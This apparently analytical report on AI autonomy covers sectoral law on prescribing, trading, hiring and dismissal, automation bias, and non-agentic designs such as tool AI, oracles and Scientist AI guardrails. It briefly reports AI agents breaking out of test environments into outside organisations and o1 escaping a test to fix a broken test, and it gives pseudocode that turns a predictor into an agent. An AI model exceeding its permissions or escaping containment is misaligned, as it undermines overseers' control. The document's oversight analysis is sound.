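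Utah could not waive federal law. The FDA's guidance treats software that makes recommendations to patients, rather than to professionals, as a device. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Doctronic's legal position therefore depends partly on the FDA's choice not to act, which the FDA could reverse.

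### The medical rules applied to the refill assistant

Nobody has applied these rules to the hypothetical clinic, so the table gives their most likely reading. The Illinois Act covers only therapy, so its column shows how the Act's wording would apply if a state copied it for prescriptions. The Utah column shows whether a clinic with the same terms as Doctronic could run each configuration.

| Configuration | Outside FDA device rules? | Illinois wording, if applied to prescribing | Utah's terms |
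|---|---|---|---|
| A: answers | Probably, if it shows the basis for its answer | Lawful | Needs no waiver |
| B: drafts | Possibly, on the same condition | Lawful if the clinician reviews the draft | Needs no waiver |
| C: asks before sending | Only if the clinician can review its earlier choices too | Probably lawful | Resembles phase one |
| D: sends, can be stopped | Probably not | Prohibited | Later phases only |
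| E: also starts and delegates | Probably not | Prohibited | Not covered |

Configuration A has an advantage under the FDA's test, because the clinician supplied the text and can check the answer against it. But A would become a device if the clinic also gave it continuous glucose monitor readings, which the agency treats as a pattern. A single laboratory result, such as the kidney test that C looks up, counts as ordinary medical information. A change in a system's inputs can therefore bring it under regulation even if its autonomy stays the same.

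B produces one specific order, so it would normally rely on the FDA's allowance for cases with a single appropriate option. C produces the same kind of order after a longer process. If its approval screen shows only a drug, a dose and a button, the clinician cannot tell that the assistant ignored an old allergy note or chose between two conflicting records. The vendor could fix this with a better screen, without removing any steps from the loop. The FDA's test therefore distinguishes two versions of C that every autonomy scale would put at the same level.

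D makes no recommendation to anyone; like E, it replaces the clinician's judgement. D and E get the same result under the FDA's test, and also under the Illinois wording. Utah's terms distinguish them because Doctronic's process begins when a patient asks for a renewal, while E chooses its own patients. Those terms would also exclude any version of C or D that adjusted a dose, because they bar the system from changing a treatment plan.

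California has moved in the opposite direction from Utah. A new law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. A clinic would struggle to defend D under that rule. It could defend C by pointing to the final approval, but a regulator might answer that the assistant had already exercised most of the judgement.

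### Algorithmic trading in EU financial law

Financial regulators had to accept machines that act without approval, because no trader could approve thousands of orders a second. MiFID II, the EU directive on financial markets that has applied since 2018, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines details of an order "with limited or no human intervention". These details include whether to place the order and its timing, price and quantity. The definition excludes systems that only pass orders to an exchange or process completed trades.

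A later EU regulation treats intervention as limited if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order. A firm can therefore fall under the definition even if a trader takes part at another stage. The definition does not cover software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity, which the trader then pursues by hand. If medical law borrowed this wording, it would cover configuration C, because the assistant chooses the dose before the clinician approves the order.

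Firms that meet the definition may trade, but they have extra duties to notify their regulator, test and monitor their systems, set trading limits, prevent erroneous orders and keep records. Detailed rules require them to check the price, value and volume of orders before sending them, and to have a "kill" function that cancels every order not yet executed. The EU imposed these duties because a faulty algorithm can flood an exchange with orders or disrupt a whole market before anyone reacts.

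A Citigroup case shows why the limits matter even when a person is closely involved. In May 2022 a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, and an algorithm began selling the rest in small pieces. It sold about $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. UK regulators, who apply rules derived from MiFID II, fined the bank about £62 million in 2024. They found that the trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it, and that the bank had no control that would have rejected the whole order.

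A fixed limit on the order's size would have prevented this, but a rule requiring human approval would not have, since the trader entered the order personally and clicked past the warning. In the clinic, the equivalent would be ordering software that refuses any prescription above a maximum quantity, whether the assistant or a clinician sends it.

### California's law on dismissal by AI

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, so no court has applied it. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents human oversight as a way to prevent abuses when employers use AI to manage workers.

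The law covers "automated decision systems", which include software built on statistics as well as AI. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, a system qualifies only if it produces a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, that assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. The definition excludes calculators, databases and spam filters but covers simple productivity scores. It does not mention goals, tools or loops.

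Employers may not rely "solely" on the system when they discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", they must have a person corroborate the decision and must tell the employee in writing afterwards. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

Suppose a warehouse scores its packers by how many items they scan in an hour, and the software recommends dismissing the slowest. The employer breaks the law if it sends the dismissal letters automatically. If a manager starts from the score, confirms it against supervisors' evaluations and sends the required notice, the dismissal complies. If the manager acts mainly on witness accounts of misconduct and the score is a minor factor, neither the ban on automatic dismissal nor the requirement for review and notice applies.

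The second rule closes much of the gap that the CJEU had to close by interpretation in the SCHUFA case. California's legislators addressed heavy reliance on a score directly, whereas a European employer that relied heavily on one would have to guess whether a court would call the score a decision. But the legislators did not define "primarily relies", so employers will have to guess how much reliance counts.

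The corroboration duty is also weaker than PYMNTS describes. PYMNTS reports that a manager must support the decision with other evidence, such as performance reviews, but the statutory wording quoted by the National Law Review also lets the reviewer use the data that produced the output. If a faulty scanner missed a third of a packer's items, the same scanner data would seem to confirm the packer's low score.

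The law is narrower than an earlier bill of the same name, which Newsom vetoed in 2025. That bill would have applied to almost all employment decisions, including hiring, promotion and work assignments, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

### A protected decision and a required human act

These rules come from different legal traditions, but most of them name a decision that matters to someone and specify what a person must do before a machine's output can settle it.

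| Rule | Protected decision | What people must do | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | One with legal or similarly significant effects | Contribute enough that automated processing does not determine the result | Unlawful unless an exception applies |
| FDA guidance | Diagnosis or treatment of a patient | Be able to review the basis for the advice | The software is a medical device |
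| Illinois Act | Therapy and treatment plans | Conduct the therapy; review and approve the plans | Unlawful |
| Utah pilot, phase one | Renewal of a prescription | Authorise each renewal | Outside the agreed terms |
| MiFID II | Details of a trading order | Test, monitor and limit the system | The firm breaches its duties |
| California SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal | Corroborate the output | The employer may not use it |

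MiFID II is the exception because it does not require human involvement in individual orders. It uses the absence of that involvement to identify firms that need stronger controls.

The protected decisions already leave records, so an inspector can start with a prescription or a dismissal letter and trace who did what. The required human acts are less exact, because "solely", "primarily" and "strongly" are matters of degree and none of these laws attaches a number to them. A sectoral rule therefore avoids disputes about whether a system is autonomous but can lead to similar disputes about how much a person contributed. Utah's phase one is much clearer because a practitioner either authorised a renewal or did not, though proving that the practitioner actually reviewed it is a separate problem.

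### What rules about single decisions miss

An agent can do serious harm without making a protected decision. Suppose the refill assistant may manage appointments and messages freely but needs a clinician's approval for every order. It moves a patient's blood test to the following week because the laboratory is busy. It marks the refill as waiting for the test, sends a reminder to the patient's old address, and closes the request after ten days without a reply. The patient runs out of medicine. The assistant never sent or refused a prescription, so a rule about prescribing would not have required anyone to review these steps.

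California's law has a similar gap. An agent that assigns shifts could cut a slow worker's hours slightly each week until the worker resigned. The worker might argue that the cuts amounted to discipline, but each one would look like ordinary scheduling, which the legislature left out of the law when it narrowed the bill.

The SCHUFA ruling is a partial answer, because it allows a court to examine an earlier step that determined the formal decision. But SCHUFA produced one score, and the German court could observe how lenders used it. In the clinic, no single step determined that the patient would go without medicine. The problem is harder if several firms' agents each contribute a step, since each firm could truthfully say that its own part was minor.

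A list of protected decisions also covers only the harms that legislators anticipated. An agent that deletes a clinic's records or sends them to the wrong person may break other laws, but it has not made a decision about treatment. Utah's agreement deals with this by permitting only what the company's proposal describes, so any new activity needs written approval. That works for one company and one task, but doing the same for every clinic in a state would take a great deal of staff time.

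MiFID II suits long chains better because its controls apply to the whole trading system and include limits on orders that nobody would consider important individually. A medical regulator could set comparable limits, such as requiring a clinician to look at any refill request left open for three days or postponed twice by the assistant. Those limits would have caught the missing refill, although somebody would first have to realise that delay was a danger worth measuring.

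## What happens when a rule that turns on human involvement is enforced?

California's limits on dismissal by AI do not take effect until July 2027, but New York City has had a comparable rule for hiring and promotion since July 2023. That rule, Local Law 144, applies to software only if an employer relies on it heavily enough, so the employer's duties depend on how much people contribute to the decision. Researchers and state auditors have examined how employers and the city responded.

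### The test in Local Law 144

New York City's law covers "automated employment decision tools". Under the definition quoted in Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*, such a tool issues a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, that an employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. It must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants in advance.

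The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies what "substantially assist or replace" means. An employer meets the test if it does any of the following:

- relies solely on the output, with no other factors
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including human judgement

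Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a software score, an interview and a work sample. The law applies if the score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, but not if the score counts for 30% and the others for 35% each, even though the software and its scores are the same. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, points out that an applicant could encounter the same tool at two employers and be protected by an audit at only one of them.

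This test is more exact than California's "primarily relies" standard because anyone who has the weight given to each factor in the decision can apply it. But usually only the employer could have those weights, and many employers never write any down. A recruiter who glances at a score and then reads the CV could not say what share of the decision came from the score.

### Why nobody could interpret a missing notice

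For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers in autumn 2023. They searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. After checking the results and emailing the employers, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

The researchers could not conclude from these figures that most employers were breaking the law. If the students found no audit report, the employer might not use a tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the law, might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It could also have commissioned an audit and withheld the results, or posted them where the students could not find them. A missing notice was equally ambiguous, because the law allows employers to send notices by post or email and the students did not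 apply for any jobs.

The researchers call this situation "null compliance", because they could count the employers that had complied but not those that should have. Of the 26 that replied to the emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and nobody outside those firms could check. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Others announced that they did not rely "solely" on such tools, which is not enough to exempt them from the law.

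The sample leans towards professional jobs because most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates. But a later, wider search also found few audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every public audit report up to November 2024 and found 44, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

The published results may also be unrepresentative. The audits report each group's "impact ratio", which is the rate at which a tool selects that group divided by the rate for the most selected group. US discrimination regulators use 0.8 as a rough warning level, although Local Law 144 sets no minimum. In *Null Compliance*, only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors had said in interviews that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer with a poor result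 has a reason not to publish, because the audit could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day.

*Null Compliance* recommends that the law cover any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer claims to use it. This would remove most of the employer's discretion over whether the law applies. It would also remove an incentive to rely less on the software, because employers would have the same duties whether they barely looked at the scores or followed them blindly.

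A legislator could keep the present test but require every employer above a certain size to file a statement that it uses no tool, that it uses one outside the law and why, or that it uses one the law covers. Failing to file would itself be a violation, and a false statement would give the city something specific to investigate. A medical regulator could similarly require each clinic to declare whether its refill assistant can send an order without approval.

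### What the state auditors found

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

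The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as the auditor's independence and the data behind the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department took those 32 companies from lists of audits that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already found, so all of them had published something. The 17 potential violations are therefore evidence of careless checking, but we can't infer anything from them about the much larger group of employers that published nothing.

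The sources disagree about whether the city could investigate without a complaint. *Null Compliance* says it had no power to do so. Timko and Schmidt report the auditors' view that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempted it. Complaints were likely to be scarce because applicants who receive no notice have no reason to suspect that software scored their applications.

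The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is a weak defence because the law makes such evidence hard to obtain. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were rare or to set up a process for finding violations that did not depend on complaints.

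The department has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm expects closer scrutiny of algorithmic decisions and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. More staff will help the city check published audits, but they won't be able to tell why an audit is missing unless they also obtain the employer's internal records.

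### Do people who approve machine outputs review them?

Even if the city could show that a recruiter took part in every decision, the recruiter might simply have followed the score. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them. Green also argues that the policies then create a false sense of security, which helps agencies justify using faulty algorithms and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

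Workload partly explains why people defer to machines. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green gives the example of staff who review automated bans of Gmail accounts and have many cases and little time. But people also defer when they aren't rushed.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates for 16 occupations, some with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, the participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The participants were not filling jobs in their own firms, so real recruiters might take more care. Still, an employer whose recruiters behaved this way could sincerely describe the AI's recommendations as a minor factor.

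Professional training only partly protects people from accepting wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. An approval step staffed by inexperienced radiologists would have let most of the wrong suggestions through.

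### When review works

The best evidence on the other side comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a risk score for each call and decide whether to open an investigation. A technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared how staff treated right and wrong scores, and found that they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

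The staff knew what the caller had said, which the model did not, and they had a working procedure for overriding the score. The radiologists saw only the scan that the AI system had supposedly read, so they had no separate source to check against. This comparison is suggestive at most, because the two studies differ in many other ways and the hotline study was not a randomised experiment. For the refill assistant, it suggests that a clinician who has just spoken to the patient will catch more errors than one who sees only the assistant's summary.

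The effect of human review also depends on the reviewer's skill relative to the AI's. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help on tasks where people were better than the AI and to reduce accuracy where the AI was better. A rule that requires human approval may therefore become less useful as models improve, unless the reviewer has a specific job, such as checking facts that the model has no access to.

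Changing the order of work can also make people think before they agree. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs such as making people decide for themselves before seeing the AI's decision. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. A clinic could have clinicians enter a dose before the screen shows the assistant's choice. Clinicians would probably then catch more errors in configuration C, where the assistant asks for approval only at the end, but the clinic would lose much of the time it bought the assistant to save.

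Green would therefore require an agency to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works before relying on that oversight. The public would then have to review and approve the justification through a democratic process. Green's proposal concerns governments, but a medical regulator could apply the first stage to vendors by asking for a trial that measures how many deliberately wrong orders clinicians catch.

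### Misdescribed systems and systems that exceed their permissions

An employer that calls a decisive score a minor factor understates its system's autonomy, even though the software works as the employer set it up to. A clinic also understates its system's autonomy if it reports that clinicians approve every order when they click through two hundred at a time.

A system can also exceed its permissions even when the firm has described it honestly. In July 2026 OpenAI found that agents it was testing for hacking ability had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that were set up incorrectly. Both developers had intended the agents to stay inside a test environment.

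These were tests of hacking, so they provide little evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would do anything similar. But they show that even a highly expert developer can be wrong about what its agents can reach.

These failures also need different remedies. Heavier penalties for false statements would discourage the first but could not prevent the second, because in the second the firm believes what it says. Better isolation would contain an agent but would not help anyone discover that a recruiter always follows the score.

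### What a regulator could demand

A regulator could require an action log that records each tool call, the permissions in force at the time, and who or what approved the action. The receiving system should keep its own copy, so that neither the agent nor the firm can edit the only record. For the refill assistant, the pharmacy or the ordering system would keep that copy.

Regulators could also use logs to test a firm's account of how much it relies on software. Suppose a New York employer says that interviews outweigh the software's score. The two will agree in most cases, but those cases don't show which counted for more, because both may reflect the same qualifications. If they disagree about 200 applicants and the employer follows the score for 180 of them, its account is hard to believe. The city could run this comparison without seeing the model if employers had to keep the scores,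 interview results and decisions.

A law could presume that a decision was automated unless the firm can produce a record of human review. Missing evidence would then count against the firm, whereas under Local Law 144 it counts against the applicant.

Records of how long clinicians spend on each approval are easy to collect and expose the worst cases, since nobody can review a medication history in two seconds. They are poor evidence that a review was adequate. If the law set a minimum of thirty seconds, a clinician could open the screen and answer an email until the time was up. Rejection rates help if the regulator also has an independent estimate of the assistant's error rate. If 2% of its orders are wrong, a clinician who approves 500 in a row has probably missed about ten errors. Without that estimate, 500 approvals could equally mean that the assistant works well. Planting errors among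 the orders tests more directly whether clinicians catch mistakes.

Technical limits on permissions are the main protection against an agent that exceeds its authority, and they work best when the system that receives the request enforces them. The ordering system could issue the assistant a password that expires after each task and works only for drafts. The 2026 incidents suggest that a regulator should not accept a diagram of such limits as proof that they work. The regulator could require the vendor to have someone try to break them, and to report any case in which an agent got past one.

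An agent identifier is a label attached to each of an agent's requests that names the agent and the organisation responsible for it. A pharmacy could trace a strange order to the right clinic within minutes and refuse unlabelled orders. But an agent with a clinician's password could send orders under the clinician's name, so identifiers depend on secure passwords. They also don't show whether a person reviewed the order.

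*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) finds that the city's rules for Local Law 144 leave the outside auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers usually lease their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can normally inspect the vendor's software or training data. The mandatory audit measures bias and does not check whether the employer was correct about being covered by the law.

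An auditor checking human involvement would need access to both the vendor's software and the employer's records of decisions. The auditor should send the report directly to the regulator, whatever the result, because an employer that controls publication can withhold a bad report. Autonomy certificates would need the same safeguards.

The law could impose liability regardless of the autonomy level a company claims. If a clinic were liable for a harmful refill whether or not it said a clinician approved the order, it would gain nothing by exaggerating the clinician's role. It would still have a reason to pay for real review, because catching an error would save it the cost of the harm. A Florida jury moved in this direction when it held Tesla partly responsible for a crash at level 2.

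Liability works best where the injury is visible and someone can trace its cause. A patient who receives the wrong drug may well find out, but a job applicant rejected because of a biased score usually gets the same letter as other unsuccessful applicants. Local Law 144 also gives applicants no right to sue under it. In hiring, liability would therefore depend on notices and records that let applicants find out what happened.

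## What non-agentic designs exist, and could they become agents?

A regulator would have less to supervise if an AI system could only answer, predict or explain, and left every action to people. Researchers have proposed several such designs, mostly because they feared that people could lose control of very capable agents. The designs prevent action by different means, such as the software around the model, the limits of its task or the way developers train it.

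### Tool AI

One of Holden Karnofsky's objections in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) was that the institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, seemed to neglect the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. A forum user reposted the objection as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

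His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It compares possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent could do the same calculation and then drive the car. Both programs predict the result of each possible action, score the results against a goal and find the action with the highest score, but they differ in whether they report that action or carry it out.

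Karnofsky thought that all the software he knew of could work as a tool. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its top candidates with a score for each. The refill assistant's configuration A, which only answers a clinician's questions, is a tool in this sense.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute classed such a tool as a "planning Oracle". The analogy with maps has a weakness, because a driver can see that a route leads into a lake, but nobody can check a plan with ten thousand steps that way. If the program scored plans against a badly chosen goal, a person might approve a harmful plan without noticing.

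### Question-answering oracles

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Much of the early work on oracles was about a superintelligent system with goals of its own, which people would confine so that it could only talk. Karnofsky regarded tool AI as importantly different because a tool would have no goals of its own.

An oracle can affect the world even if it is confined, because people act on its answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this could go wrong. If developers trained an oracle to maximise its long-term accuracy, it might learn to give answers that make the world more predictable. An oracle with no such incentive could still make self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose it forecasts a shortage of a blood pressure drug, and clinics cause the shortage by stocking up. If it had forecast normal supplies,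 clinics wouldn't have stocked up and there would have been no shortage. Either forecast would have been correct, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the oracle gives.

One remedy is to ask the oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer. The oracle then has a single correct forecast to find, but that forecast describes a world in which clinics did not react, so it may be a poor guide for clinics that do. Bengio and colleagues also warn that if the assumption that nobody reads the answer contradicts what the system has learned, the probability may become undefined, and any answer would then count as correct.

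### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected that studies of superintelligence usually modelled AI as a single rational agent, although the systems developers were building looked quite unlike minds. His alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, is a large collection of systems that each do a particular task.

Sotala (2020) defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translator would count, even though it would need to know a great deal about history and engineering. In his slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler explains how such services could become general. AI research and development is a set of tasks that AI could automate. Automated research could then produce a new service for any task, so no single system would have to do everything.

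This design allows agents but limits them. *Comprehensive AI services* quotes Drexler's description of agents as "a class of service-providing products", and Sotala's definition includes agents that learn in separate episodes, each with a fixed end. Configuration D, which sends orders without approval, could therefore qualify as a service if each run handled one refill and stopped within two minutes. The clinic could also link several bounded services, one to find prescriptions about to run out, one to choose doses and one to send orders, which together would do most of what configuration E does.

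### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. They argue that dangerous agency depends on three properties: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. The Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only state probabilities.

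It has two parts. The world model takes observations and generates theories that could explain them, each with a probability. A theory gains probability if it fits the data and loses it for being complicated. Every extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its starting probability, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is true. In simplified form, it averages over the theories:

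$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{\text{theories}} P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, theory})$$

Suppose a patient's blood pressure has risen. The world model assigns a 70% probability to the theory that the patient stopped taking the tablets and 30% to the theory that the dose is too low. A clinician asks how likely prescribing a double dose would be to lower the pressure within a month. If the chance is 20% under the first theory and 80% under the second, the answer is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 38%. A system that used only the more likely theory would have answered 20%.

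There are far too many theories to add up in practice, so a neural network would approximate the result. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power. The system would also start afresh with each question, so that it lacks the lasting memory of a goal that an agent needs.

The design treats human writing as evidence. If a forum post claims that a drug is harmless, the training data would record that someone made the claim, and the system would separately estimate whether the claim is true. The aim is to stop the system from imitating people, whose writing reflects goals such as self-preservation.

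Bengio and colleagues also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail, meaning a check on another system's actions before they take effect:

1. The world model generates plausible interpretations of a safety rule, such as "do not harm the patient".
2. The inference machine estimates the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of them.
3. If the probability is above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action.

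A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), gives a more exact rule for releasing the system's own predictions. The system withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm) by at least a threshold, α, compared with not releasing it. If α is 1, the system would withhold an answer that raised the chance of harm from 1% to 3%, because the log-odds would rise by about 1.12. It would release one that raised the chance from 50% to 52%, because the same two-point increase adds only about 0.08 to the log-odds. Whoever sets α therefore has to consider how dangerous the situation already is.

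The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. The 2026 paper acknowledges that cases where withholding is risky need a separate analysis. The clinic is one such case, because blocking a refill can leave a patient without medicine.

### What LawZero has built and published

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, he planned to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. In his view, this scale is important because a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. In September 2026, the Canadian and German governments committed C$300 million to pay for more researchers and computing power, according to BetaKit's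 *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

The main technical result so far is the 2026 paper's safety argument. It asks how likely training is to produce a predictor whose use would raise the risk of serious harm above a set limit, even with the guardrail in place. The answer has an upper bound:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

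Suppose untrained predictors are grouped by the size of their errors on the training objective. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R*<sub>shell</sub> were one in a billion and *C*<sub>bad</sub> were 100, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in ten million.

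These numbers are invented, and the theorem doesn't supply real ones. The paper gives reasons to expect both to be small. Serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which a random predictor is very unlikely to do. Training would also never reward a predictor for the effects of its use, so training would not directly favour dangerous predictors. This argument is reasonable, but the bound depends on the accuracy of those two estimates.

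The paper also leaves out several problems that would matter to a regulator. It specifies requirements for turning ordinary text into records of who claimed what, but does not give a finished procedure. It does not cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data, attempts to manipulate the system through its questions, or agents built on top of the predictor.

LawZero's *Research* also lists a non-technical overview of the design and an experiment on existing language models. In the experiment, models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal calculations, and could often identify which sentence was affected. This result may help researchers understand whether a model can detect that it is in training, but the experiment did not test Scientist AI.

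LawZero has not publicly demonstrated a complete Scientist AI, or shown that one could match the accuracy of leading models or stop a capable agent from doing harm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test its assumptions. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said that researchers were still building the system.

### Why tools might become agents

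The main objection to all these designs is that people will have strong reasons to turn them into agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that systems limited to computation will be less useful and less intelligent than agents, so developers and their customers will prefer agents.

Software that can act is often more useful than software that only makes suggestions. If a clinician needs one minute to read and carry out each of the assistant's suggestions, 300 prescription refills take five hours. A clinic that lets the software act can spend that time on patients or employ fewer staff. In fields such as share trading, a system that waits for a person may be too slow to be useful.

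The argument about intelligence would apply even if nobody minded the delay. Branwen holds that all problems are reinforcement-learning problems, in which a system improves by choosing actions and learning from the results. Even in a prediction task such as diagnosing a rash from a photograph, a system will probably do better if it can request a second photograph or a blood test. It may learn faster if it can also choose which past cases to study and how long to work on each one. On this view, preventing a system from acting also makes it less able to find things out.

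*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool's own advice may favor making it an agent. Suppose someone asks a very capable planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act.

In a more recent version of the objection, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI systems behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not the developers intend it. Its examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of a test environment to fix a broken test. It adds that companies are also building agents deliberately because customers want them.

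Current products support the argument about usefulness, since most widely used agents run on models that can also simply answer questions. The argument about intelligence is harder to judge from these products, because developers first train the models to predict text and then reward them for good answers. The models' success therefore does not show how far prediction alone could have gone.

### Can prediction do without rewards for outcomes?

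Defenders of non-agentic AI reply that a language model gets most of its general ability from training on a fixed body of data. The software that turns such a model into an agent can be simple by comparison. They accept that people will build agents, but deny that the most intelligent part of the system has to be an agent.

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper describes a stricter version, called "consequence invariance", in which training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world. Developers could train a predictor on old records showing which patients were hospitalized after a dose change. They could not reward it for a fall in admissions at clinics that followed its advice, or use that fall to choose between two versions. They could add the new admissions to a later dataset as ordinary observations. The predictor could still forecast what would happen if a clinic followed its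 advice, because forecasting a result is different from being rewarded for causing it.

The 2025 paper also addresses Branwen's point about gathering information. Scientist AI could suggest the experiments most likely to show which of its theories is right, and human researchers would run them and add the results to the data. In the example of the patient with high blood pressure, it might suggest measuring the drug in the patient's blood, since the two theories predict different results.

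That would recover some of the advantage of acting, though an agent that ran its own experiments could learn from many more in the same time. Nobody yet knows how much less capable a system would be if it were trained without any outcome rewards. The difference may not matter much to a sectoral regulator, because a program that answers questions about refills does not have to be the most intelligent system available.

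These replies do little to weaken the argument about usefulness, because a clinic would still save just as much time by letting a consequence-invariant predictor send orders. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures are not enough and also call for legislation and international treaties. A law requiring all clinics to keep the approval step could remove some of the commercial pressure, since no clinic could gain an advantage by dropping it.

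### How to turn a predictor into an agent

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent. The user would repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, have other software carry out the answer, and include the result in the next question. A programmer could do something similar with an ordinary chatbot by putting configuration A in an execution loop and asking "What should be done next?" each time.

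A system that states only probabilities needs just a little more software:

```
record = the patient's file
repeat:
    for each step in [check kidney test, message patient, send order, stop]:
        p = predictor("patient has the drug by Friday", given record and step)
    best = the step with the highest p
    if best is "stop": end
    carry out best and add the result to record
```

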